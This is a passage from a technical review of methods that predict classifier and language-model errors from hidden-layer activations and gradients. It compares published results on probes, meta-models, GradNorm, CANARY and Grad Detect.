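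At the same thresholds, precision on the pool with CIFAR-100 was about 0.71 with the probes and 0.54 with softmax confidence. The probes therefore accept roughly 1,900 of the 10,000 unfamiliar pictures, compared with about 3,800 for softmax confidence. These comparisons leave out the boosted meta-model on output probabilities, which is a stronger baseline than softmax confidence.

### Which layers the meta-model relies on

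In boosted trees, an input's feature importance is the total improvement in fit from every split that uses it. With clean labels, the most important inputs were the last layer's top two scores. A high top score and a wide gap to the second suggest a right answer, and softmax confidence captures much the same information.

With noisy labels, the meta-model made almost no use of layer 17, the last layer. It relied most on the top two or three scores at layer 16, and to some extent on layers 12 to 15. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this avoided the effects of the label noise, to which the last layer is directly exposed.

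Later work partly supports the idea that noise does more damage near the output. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) searches for mislabelled pictures using a network's intermediate features because later layers are more prone to memorize wrong labels. It argues that gradients shrink as they pass back through the network, so noisy labels change the early layers less. This argument is weaker for a ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry gradients past the layers that would shrink them. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) measured how far label noise turns each layer's gradient away from the gradient that clean labels would give. The deviation generally grew with depth in ResNets and some similar networks, but in DenseNet-121 this pattern was often weak or reversed.

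Importance scores do not show that the meta-model needed layers 12 to 15, though, and one without those layers might have done just as well. Probes on neighbouring layers give similar outputs, and boosting can divide importance among similar inputs almost arbitrarily.

### Intermediate layers or a second classifier?

Layer 16 also provides weak support for using intermediate features, because the base network computes its answer from that layer's activations (perhaps after averaging them over positions in the picture). A softmax probe on layer 16 is a second version of the network's last layer, fitted on 10,000 pictures that the network never saw. The network may have memorized many of the wrong labels in its training data. The probe has far fewer weights to memorize with, and random label noise partly averages out, so the probe may be the better classifier. In that case, the meta-model can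 find errors by comparing the network's answers with the probe's, and the gain is little evidence about the value of earlier layers.

A meta-model that reads only the network's output and the probe on layer 16 would separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. If it scored 0.88, the refitted last layer would account for the whole gain, and the other fifteen hidden-layer probes would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 0.80, the gain would come from the earlier layers. Fitting all the probes on the network's original 30,000 pictures would remove the advantage of new data, but it would be a less decisive test because the late activations on memorized pictures may already reflect the wrong labels. The probes could then fail on those pictures even if the layers contain useful information about new ones.

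Experiments with a related method show how much a second classifier can do by itself. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, proposed the ALICE score, which estimates the probability that a classifier's error on an input is below a chosen tolerance δ. They start by summing over the possible true classes cⱼ:

p(error < δ | x) = Σⱼ p(error < δ | cⱼ, x) p(cⱼ | x)

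Next they split the sum by whether x resembles the training data, an event they call D. They assume that the classifier always fails on unfamiliar inputs, so that part of the sum becomes zero. What remains is a lower bound:

p(error < δ | x) ≥ p(D | x) Σⱼ 1[error(cⱼ) < δ] p(cⱼ | x, D)

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier's output would be close enough to right when the true class is cⱼ, and 0 otherwise. If the error is simply right or wrong, only the class that the classifier chose survives in the sum, and the score becomes

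ALICE = p(D | x) × (the class probe's probability for the classifier's answer)

To estimate p(D | x), Rajendran and LeVine fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations and find what share of that class's training examples lie further from its centre than x does. The estimate is the largest share over all classes. Suppose a network answers "deer", a probe on its second-to-last layer gives "deer" a probability of 0.3, and half of the closest class's training examples lie further out than x. The ALICE score is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Unlike Chen and colleagues' meta-model, ALICE needs no error labels, and it uses a single layer. They got the best results from the second-to-last layer.

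ALICE was evaluated by its average precision in finding inputs with a small error, averaged over 100 error tolerances. Its advantage over softmax confidence was negligible when the image network VGG16 was properly trained on CIFAR-100 (0.978 against 0.975), but larger when the network was overfitted (0.738 against 0.659).

ALICE's most striking gains came from classical models on small images of digits. An overfitted support vector machine classified only 26% of the digits correctly. Its own confidence scored 0.200, while ALICE scored 0.981. A support vector machine has no hidden layers, so ALICE's class probe presumably had to work from the image itself. If so, the gain must come from comparing the machine's predictions with those of a better classifier. Chen and colleagues' noisy-label experiment is a milder case, with a poor base network and a probe that may be better.

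### The Dirichlet meta-model

An ablation by Shen and colleagues is the closest to the missing control, although it tests the detection of unfamiliar pictures, not errors. Their meta-model attaches a small trainable layer to each of several intermediate layers of a frozen network and combines the results in a final layer. They train it on the base network's training set to predict the true class, not whether the base network is wrong.

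The meta-model gives each class a positive number αc = exp(gc(x)), where gc is its raw output for class c. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the ways to divide probability among the classes. The predicted probability of a class is αc / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's. With two classes, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) give the same predicted probabilities, 0.5 for each class, but every division is equally likely under the first, while the second puts nearly all its weight on divisions close to even.

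The difference matters because a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The picture may be ambiguous between familiar classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. To detect pictures of the second kind, Shen and colleagues use the mutual information between the class and the division, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the divisions. It is 0.19 nats for (1, 1) and 0.005 for (50, 50).

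Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over examples with true class y:

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

ψ is the digamma function, and the first two terms equal the expected log probability of the true class. KL measures how far the predicted distribution is from a flat one, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. Shen and colleagues stop training when the meta-model best separates validation pictures from copies with added noise, because stopping at the lowest validation loss gave overconfident scores.

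For a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, they tested how well several versions told CIFAR-10 pictures from five other sets of pictures. Averaged over the five sets, the AUROC values are:

| Classifier | Layers it reads | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | last | softmax confidence | 0.877 |
| Refitted last layer | last | softmax confidence | 0.917 |
| Meta-model with ordinary softmax | several | softmax confidence | 0.919 |
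| Dirichlet meta-model | last | mutual information | 0.902 |
| Dirichlet meta-model | several | mutual information | 0.984 |

With a softmax output, refitting the last layer accounts for almost all of the improvement, and adding the intermediate layers raises the average by only 0.002. The refit used no new images, so its gain must come from the second round of training and the stopping rule. With the Dirichlet output, the intermediate layers add 0.082. They clearly help to recognize unfamiliar images, which can differ from the training data in simple features such as texture. The stopping rule may inflate these results, because it selects the model by its performance on a similar task.

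The Dirichlet meta-model is much less impressive at finding ordinary mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and 0.858 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.921 and 0.868 for the base network's softmax confidence. Its AUPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.542, compared with 0.466 for softmax confidence. But the meta-model makes its own class predictions, and Shen and colleagues score it on its own mistakes rather than the base network's, so the comparison does not show how well it would find the base network's mistakes.

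Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, come closer to a fair comparison between layers. They trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels. All 12 classifiers learned from the same pictures, so none had an advantage from fresh data. The share of the last layer's errors that at least one other layer got right ranged from 18% to 76% across 16 datasets.

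The high shares are partly due to counting an error as recovered if any of the eleven other layers gets it right. On a two-class set of tissue images, the other layers recovered 69% of 4,202 errors, but eleven coin tosses per image would recover nearly all of them. The 18% on ImageNet is more convincing. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, whereas the classifier on layer 11 alone was right on 12% of the last layer's errors (1,356 of 10,971). Some information is therefore easy to read from layer 11 but not from the last layer, even when both get a new classifier. This helps predict errors only if layer 11 also agrees with the last layer on most of the images that the last layer gets right. The result also may not carry over to an ordinary classifier, because the network was trained without labels and its last layer was not tuned to the classes.

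### Disagreement between layers

Some error detectors use disagreement between layers directly, without a meta-model to weigh each probe output. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) describes a small network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, although one or more of its hidden layers seem to indicate the correct digit. The paper's tool, SelfChecker, compares an input's activations at each layer with the distribution of training activations for each class and infers the class that fits best. It raises an alarm if most layers' inferred classes differ from the network's answer. As *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) explains, SelfChecker first tries combinations of layers on validation data and keeps a set that works well. Without this selection, early layers that barely separate the classes could outvote the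 useful ones.

*Prophecy* (2025) replaces the vote with explicit rules. It fits a decision tree to a layer's activations and turns the branches into conditions, such as which neurons are on or off. These rules separate right answers from wrong ones and are easier to read than a list of 170 weights.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces Neural-network Invariant Checking, a method for detecting adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make the network fail. The method builds two kinds of model from normal inputs. A value invariant describes the usual activations of a single layer, and a provenance invariant describes which activations in one layer usually lead to which activations in the next. An input that fits each layer separately can still violate a provenance invariant if the step between the layers is unusual. The detector combines the results of all these models.

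The method detected over 90% of the altered inputs across 11 kinds of attack on 13 networks. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of normal inputs in most cases, and up to 15% on ImageNet. But these results are weak evidence that it would catch ordinary mistakes, because an attack pushes activations into unusual patterns, whereas a natural picture of a deer that looks like a horse may produce the same activations as a normal picture of a horse at every layer.

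Across Di Salvo and colleagues' 16 datasets, the other layers recovered more of the last layer's errors where the layers' raw scores were more alike on pictures that they both got wrong (a correlation of −0.77 between recovery and the distance between scores). More disagreement between layers therefore does not necessarily mean more useful information. The researchers conclude that the layers act as slightly different readings of one shared signal rather than as independent predictions. However, the number of classes probably affects both recovery and distance, so the correlation is weak evidence for that explanation.

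### Recent results on image models

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested what an image classifier's features add to softmax confidence. They compared 20 error detectors on five ImageNet networks, using 77 sets of corrupted or unusual pictures for each. Detectors that relied mainly on distances between features usually did worse than softmax confidence. On one network, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. The distance mostly measured how well the picture fitted its class, which the confidence already reflected.

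Their own detector, CANARY, therefore removes the directions in which the features vary most before it measures anything. If φ(x) is the second-to-last layer's feature vector, μ its average over correctly classified training pictures, and V the matrix of the 512 directions with the largest variation, the remainder is

r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)

CANARY measures the distance from r(x) to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles s_r and s_m, relative to correctly classified validation pictures, and combines them:

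S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w is the only part tuned on error labels. It came out between 0.70 and 0.95, so softmax confidence dominates the score.

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 379 of the 385 tests by AUROC, and its worst loss was 0.0002. Its gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on one vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was the least reliable. Of two versions of the same transformer that differed only in their final training, the one with the worse confidence also gained more, 0.42 points compared with 0.08. This fits Chen and colleagues' results, where hidden layers added nothing to a confidence score of 0.91 but a lot to one of 0.74. CANARY cannot detect a mistake if the picture's features are typical of the wrong class.

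Much larger improvements are suspect if the baseline is unusually weak. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations of successive layers as signals and trains a detector on their frequencies and other statistics. On CIFAR-10, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.505 for softmax confidence. Softmax confidence scores 0.91 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, Chen and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues, so a value near chance suggests a problem in the set-up. The detector's scores also varied widely across the three training runs (0.909, 0.500 and 0.962). Removing one of the two frequency analyses raised the first run's score to 0.958.

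Other recent work does not use hidden layers at all. Totakura and Chakraborty's meta-model, for example, takes only the image as input. But for tasks with more complex outputs, internal features can help predict errors that class probabilities do not describe. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, studied an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them. They trained one error predictor on the detector's outputs and the position and size of each box, and another on the same inputs plus internal features. They compared the two in 16 conditions, covering everyday photographs and driving scenes at several stages of the detector's training.

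The internal features improved AUPR, corrected for how common each error type was and averaged over the types, in 15 of the 16 conditions. They helped in all 16 for boxes in the wrong place, duplicate boxes and boxes drawn around background, but in only 2 for correctly placed boxes with the wrong class. The detector's class probabilities already bear directly on the class, but they are much less informative about whether the box is in the right place. Better ranking usually did not bring better calibration. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, improved in only 4 of the 16 conditions.

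## Gradients as features

Probes and feature distances use the activations that an input produces, but an error predictor can also use the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights. In training, a large gradient means the weights have to change a lot to fit an example. The predictor can compute the same gradient for a new input and treat a large value as a sign that the network may be wrong.

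The loss normally requires the correct answer, which is unknown when the network is in use. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, used the network's own prediction in its place:

1. Run the network on the input and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Compute the loss −log p(ŷ), as if ŷ were the correct label.
3. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the layers to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Leave the weights as they are.
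4. Reduce each layer's gradient to a few numbers, such as its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries).
5. Apply a threshold to one of these numbers, or give them all to a meta-model.

If the network is already certain of ŷ, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly need to change. If it is unsure, making it certain would take a larger adjustment, which Oberdiek and colleagues call "re-learning-stress".

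### What the last layer's gradient contains

For the output layer, the gradient has a simple formula. Let h be the last hidden vector, W the output weights and p the output probabilities, and let e be a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The derivative of −log p(ŷ) with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − eₖ. The weight from hidden entry hⱼ to class k affects only that logit, in proportion to hⱼ, so the derivative with respect to this weight is (pₖ − eₖ)hⱼ. Written as a matrix with one row per class, the gradient is

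∇L = (p − e)hᵀ

Its L1 norm splits into two factors:

‖∇L‖₁ = (Σₖ |pₖ − eₖ|) × (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) = 2(1 − p(ŷ)) · ‖h‖₁

The first factor is 2(1 − p(ŷ)) because the predicted class contributes 1 − p(ŷ) and the other classes' probabilities sum to the same amount.

Suppose p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ‖h‖₁ = 4. Then p − e = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), whose absolute values sum to 0.6, and the norm is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Another input with the same probabilities but ‖h‖₁ = 8 has a norm of 4.8. Softmax confidence is 0.7 in both cases, so this gradient adds only the size of the last hidden vector. Anyone who has p and h can compute the norm without backpropagation. A meta-model that receives p(ŷ) and ‖h‖₁ separately can also combine them in more ways than one that receives only the norm.

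Earlier layers add more. If a fully connected layer has input a, its gradient is δaᵀ, where

δ = Jᵀ(p − e)

and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the layer's outputs. The L1 norm is ‖δ‖₁ · ‖a‖₁, so it depends on the size of the layer's input and on how sensitive the logits are to the layer. Both could be related to errors in ways that the output probabilities do not show.

But p − e is a factor in every layer's gradient, which seriously weakens gradients as a way to catch confident mistakes. If the network gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.999, the factor ‖p − e‖₁ in the last layer's norm is only 0.002. For the norm to reach 2.4, as in the first example, ‖h‖₁ would have to be 1,200 instead of 4.

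### Ordinary mistakes by image classifiers

Oberdiek and colleagues tested the method on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained ten small convolutional networks, each on a different random split of the data, with 60,000 digits for training and 200,000 for testing. Softmax confidence separated errors from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.9782. The best gradient measures, including the Euclidean norm, reached 0.9778.

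Combining the measures did not help. Oberdiek and colleagues fitted several meta-models on 20,000 further digits, using the entropy of the output probabilities and all the gradient measures from every layer as inputs. The best, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.9779. Without the penalty, the score fell to 0.9476, probably because the 20,000 digits contained few errors to learn from. A small neural network scored 0.9459, although it was the only meta-model that gained from the early layers' gradients.

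Adding 200 images of random noise, labelled as errors, to the neural-network meta-model's training data raised its AUROC on misread digits to 0.9651, still below softmax confidence. Extra examples helped more on inputs that contained no digit. On a mixture of other characters, photographs and noise, the meta-model scored 0.806 when trained only on digits and 0.966 after also training on 200 examples each of noise, photographs and unfamiliar characters. Softmax confidence scored 0.958.

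*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) changed step 2. Its detector blurs the picture slightly, runs the network on the blurred copy and computes the loss with the original prediction as the label. If the network now predicts a different class, the original class gets a low probability and the gradient grows, even if the original prediction was confident. The detector then takes the L1 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and feeds the norms to a logistic regression. For a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, this regression has only 35 parameters.

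On ordinary errors, GraN's AUROC was 0.893 on CIFAR-10, 0.919 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.933 on MNIST. Lust and Condurache compared it with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the position of an input's activations relative to those of 100 training images. That detector scored 0.873 on CIFAR-10, 0.835 on SVHN and 0.974 on MNIST. The MNIST scores are based on roughly 60 errors, because the network got about 3% of its test pictures wrong and a fifth of those errors went into the detector's test set.

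The comparison has no softmax baseline, so it cannot show whether the gradients provide any information beyond the output probabilities. Softmax confidence scored 0.91 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in the experiments described earlier, though with different networks. The blurring also makes the gradients' contribution harder to judge, because a predictor that uses only probabilities could compare them before and after blurring. Lust and Condurache found that blurring improved the results but was not essential.

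### Unfamiliar pictures and the size of the hidden vector

Most of the evidence on ‖h‖₁ comes from a different task, detecting pictures that belong to none of the network's classes. In an early example, *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) backpropagated from an artificial label that marks every class as correct, then trained a small classifier on the gradient norms. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier detected SVHN pictures with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.883 for softmax confidence. However, they had trained the classifier on other SVHN pictures, so this result doesn't show how well it detects kinds of unfamiliar pictures that were not in its training data.

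Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, avoided this with GradNorm, a score that needs no training. It backpropagates from a uniform target, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. At the last layer, this replaces e with the uniform vector:

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

A high value now indicates a familiar picture, because the probabilities of a confident prediction are far from uniform.

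The change of target matters because Huang and colleagues found that familiar pictures tend to have larger hidden vectors. Suppose a familiar picture has p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ‖h‖₁ = 8, and an unfamiliar one has p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and ‖h‖₁ = 4. With the network's own prediction as the label, both have a gradient norm of 4.8, because the unfamiliar picture's lower confidence raises the norm as much as its smaller hidden vector lowers it. With the uniform target, the norm is 5.87 for the familiar picture and 0.53 for the unfamiliar one. In their experiments, the uniform target worked much better than the predicted class.

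On a ResNet trained on ImageNet and tested with four sets of unfamiliar pictures, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.793 for softmax confidence. The hidden vector's size alone scored 0.747 and the probability factor alone 0.817, so the two complement each other. Using the gradients of all layers instead of only the last one lowered the average AUROC to 0.811.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, asked whether these results need gradients at all. Since GradNorm is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, they tested the parts separately and in other combinations. They used six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which one set is familiar and another unfamiliar, and also Huang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark. The average AUROC values include:

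| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Softmax confidence × ‖h‖₁ | 0.913 | 0.821 |
| Distance of p from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Distance of p from uniform × ‖h‖₁ (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × ‖h‖₁ | 0.896 | 0.879 |

Energy is log Σₖ exp(lₖ), which depends on the offset of the logits that softmax discards. On ImageNet, multiplying energy by ‖h‖₁ gives a better detector than GradNorm without differentiating a loss. On the small datasets, the two scores taken from the probability factors of gradient methods reached 0.933 and 0.935, while the best gradient score reached 0.926. That gap is small compared with the variation between the six pairings, but it gives no reason to run a backward pass.

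The hidden vector's size is also an unreliable signal. Using it helps on ImageNet but hurts on average on the small datasets, where the effect depends on the pairing of training and test datasets. Multiplying by ‖h‖₁ raised the AUROC for SVHN pictures from 0.948 to 0.995 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered the AUROC for MNIST pictures from 0.811 to 0.735 for a network trained on SVHN.

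Igoe and colleagues also tested the common explanation that gradient methods work because unfamiliar pictures would require the network to learn new features, which produces large gradients. They argue that fitting one picture requires no new features, since the network can adjust its output for that picture while ignoring all others. They therefore added one familiar picture from each class to the loss, so that a good fit would require the network to tell the pictures apart. If the explanation were right, the gradients of the whole network should then have been the most informative, but they scored 0.787, compared with 0.925 for those of the last layer alone.

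Neither Huang and colleagues nor Igoe and colleagues tested whether the size of h helps to find errors on familiar pictures. It may help less there, because a picture that closely resembles the wrong class may also produce a large hidden vector. Shin and Kim point out that, to first order, softmax confidence does not change when the features change at right angles to its gradient. The size of h can reflect some of these changes, but only as a single number.

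### Object detectors

Gradients have worked better for object detectors, whose loss also depends on the position of each box. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues trained meta-models to predict whether a detected box contains a real object or is a false alarm.

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object and keeps only the best. Riedlinger and colleagues treat the kept box as the correct answer and compute the loss of the overlapping boxes of the same class against it. They leave out boxes elsewhere in the picture, because the loss would otherwise penalize correct detections of other objects. For the detector YOLOv3, they take the gradients of three parts of the loss (position, presence of an object and class) at each of the last two layers. They summarize each of the six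 gradients by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and two norms, and train boosted trees to predict false alarms from these values.

They compared the gradients with two other sources of information. MetaDetect, an earlier method, uses only the detector's output, including the overlapping boxes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 30 times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The AUROC values for YOLOv3 on three sets of pictures were:

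| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| Gradients | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| Dropout | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| MetaDetect and gradients | 0.952 | 0.886 | 0.985 |
| MetaDetect and dropout | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.984 |
| All three | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.986 |

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the gradients beat the detector's own score by 0.043 AUROC. MetaDetect achieves most of that gain without gradients, beating the score by 0.033. Adding gradients to MetaDetect raises AUROC by another 0.015 on COCO and by 0.003 on the driving scenes of KITTI. The two methods may perform similarly because they use much of the same information. When the overlapping boxes place the object in different locations, the loss against the kept box is large, and MetaDetect can measure those differences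 directly from the output.

Even so, a modest gain in AUROC can matter at a particular threshold. KITTI's evaluation images contain 1,152 pedestrians. At a threshold that allowed about 1,100 false alarms, the detector's own score missed more than 50 pedestrians, while the gradient-based meta-model missed almost none. If false alarms and missed pedestrians count equally, the detector's own score did slightly better, with a minimum of about 350 total errors.

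### Language models

The last-layer formula also applies to a language model's next-token prediction, but ‖h‖ adds less information there because the normalization step before the output layer keeps the vector's Euclidean length nearly constant, apart from the effect of learned scaling factors. Any new information in the gradients must therefore come mainly from earlier layers or from the gradient's direction.

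Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use the size of the gradient and train no meta-model. They start from the idea that training data never determines the weights exactly. Let g be the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty in the weights. For small changes in the weights, the probability changes almost linearly, so its variance is approximately

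gᵀΣg

Nobody can compute Σ for a large language model, so Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally and independently uncertain. The variance then becomes ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. They argue that estimating Σ from substitute training data can be worse, because the estimate understates uncertainty on the topics the substitute data covers. In a test with a small text classifier, the identity matrix preserved the ranking of cases better than estimates from any single topic.

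The method adds a second estimate, p(1 − p), for uncertainty that more training data would not remove. The two estimates overlap. For the output layer of a two-class network, ‖g‖² equals 2p²(1 − p)²‖h‖₂², where ‖h‖₂ is the Euclidean length of h, so both estimates are small when p is close to 0 or 1. For longer answers, the method uses the average probability of the tokens.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the combined estimate had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared, but only 0.63. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it performed close to chance. They suggest that uncertainty about the weights is informative when a model is choosing between plausible answers, and much less so when it has to recall a fact.

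*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the gradient's direction instead of its size and reports much higher scores on the same two sets of questions. The method appends a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to each question and computes the gradient of that reply's loss, rather than backpropagating from the model's own answer. From labelled examples, it computes separate average gradients at each layer for questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. For a new question, it measures the cosine similarity between the new gradient and these averages, and a small transformer predicts the outcome from the similarities at all layers.

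On TriviaQA, they tested 11 models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights:

| Predictor | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74–0.81 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.73–0.79 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.69–0.77 |

Semantic entropy samples ten answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. In Kamat and colleagues' results, softmax confidence outperforms the probe on every model, although they write that the probe outperforms all methods based on the output.

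Grad Detect's lead over the probe is weak evidence that the gradients themselves help. The probe uses a single layer, while Grad Detect combines all of them. Grad Detect's features also depend on activations. At a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input activations and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The similarity of two such gradients is the similarity of their δ's multiplied by the similarity of their a's. A fair control would apply the same averages, similarities and small transformer to the activations alone.

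The comparison also lacks a predictor that reads only the question. Grad Detect uses a fixed reply instead of the text of the model's answer, so it may largely be measuring how hard the question is. The layer results fit this reading. Kamat and colleagues write that the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal, but the first five layers alone keep 96% to 97% of the full accuracy. Information this easy to find near the input could come from the question's wording or topic.

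The method is 94% to 99% accurate at predicting whether a model will decline to answer. Separating correct from incorrect answers is much harder, with 71% to 78% accuracy on balanced data.

### The cost of a backward pass

For most layers, a forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication and a full backward pass takes two, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient of its input. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also takes more memory, because the layers' activations have to stay available until the backward pass reaches them, and a full gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. An error predictor needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas training adds up the gradients of many examples.

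Stopping the backward pass early reduces computation. GradNorm needs only the last layer, where the formula gives the norm with almost no extra computation. Riedlinger and colleagues calculate that the gradients of the last two layers take about as many operations as Monte Carlo dropout near the output, but their method must process boxes one at a time, while the dropout runs can happen in parallel.

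For a language model with 3 billion weights, Kamat and colleagues report that a forward pass takes 45 milliseconds, or 92 with Grad Detect added. The backward pass accounts for 38 of the extra 47 milliseconds. It takes less time than the rule above implies because the method computes weight gradients for only one matrix per layer. Using only the last five layers lowers the total to 68 milliseconds, compared with 450 for semantic entropy. They also report that processing 1,000 examples on a model of this size takes two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds per example. The longer time presumably includes work such as storing the gradients to build the averages. A linear probe avoids nearly all of this extra computation because it needs only a weighted sum of activations that the forward pass has already computed.

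## Language-model hidden states: which token, layer and classifier

A 32-layer language model that writes a 100-token answer computes 3,200 hidden states for the answer alone, one per layer for each token. In a model with 7 billion weights, each hidden state is a vector of about 4,000 numbers. Building an error predictor requires choosing which of these vectors to read and what kind of classifier to train on them.

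A language model outputs text rather than a class, and the whole text gets a single error label even though one word may decide whether it is right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply with a long sentence about Hartford. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared such replies with reference answers for ten sets of questions, mostly using simple rules.

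### Early predictors

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added a small output layer, called a value head, that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. To create the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "not known".

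Training changed all the base network's weights along with the new head, so the result does not show what a probe could have read from the original activations. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating new trivia questions that it usually got right from the rest. The target also describes the question, not a particular answer, and lucky guesses can raise it. For example, a model asked to name a composite number will be right about three times in four if it picks at random from 1 to 100.

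Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the base network unchanged. Their method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), passes the hidden state at a statement's last token to a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which outputs the probability that the statement is true. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested each topic with a classifier trained on the other five. At the best of the five layers tested, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, got 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

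These labels record whether a supplied sentence is true, not whether the base network made a mistake. Azaria and Mitchell therefore also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.76 at its best layer, compared with 0.60 for BERT. Its accuracy was 71% after they set the threshold using some of these sentences, while GPT-4 judged 84% correctly from the text alone.

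Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained on a target that needs no reference answers. For each question, they stored a hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and used another language model to group these by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H is 0.61 when seven of the ten answers agree and the other three share a different meaning, and 0 when all ten agree. A threshold divides the questions into high and low entropy, and a logistic regression learns to predict the group from the stored hidden state. After training, the regression needs only one answer per question instead of ten.

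Semantic entropy probes predict a model's uncertainty rather than its errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, so even a perfect probe would miss the mistake. But Kossen and colleagues found that these probes detected errors on new tasks better than probes trained on right-or-wrong labels. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its activations should reveal uncertainty more directly than whether an answer agrees with outside facts. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy still worked better than using the probes.

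### Before the answer

The last token of the prompt is the first place where a hidden state can depend on the whole question, and a probe there can give a warning before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They averaged the hidden states of questions that the model later answered correctly (μ₊) and of those it got wrong (μ₋), and scored new questions along the line between the two averages:

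w = μ₊ − μ₋

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

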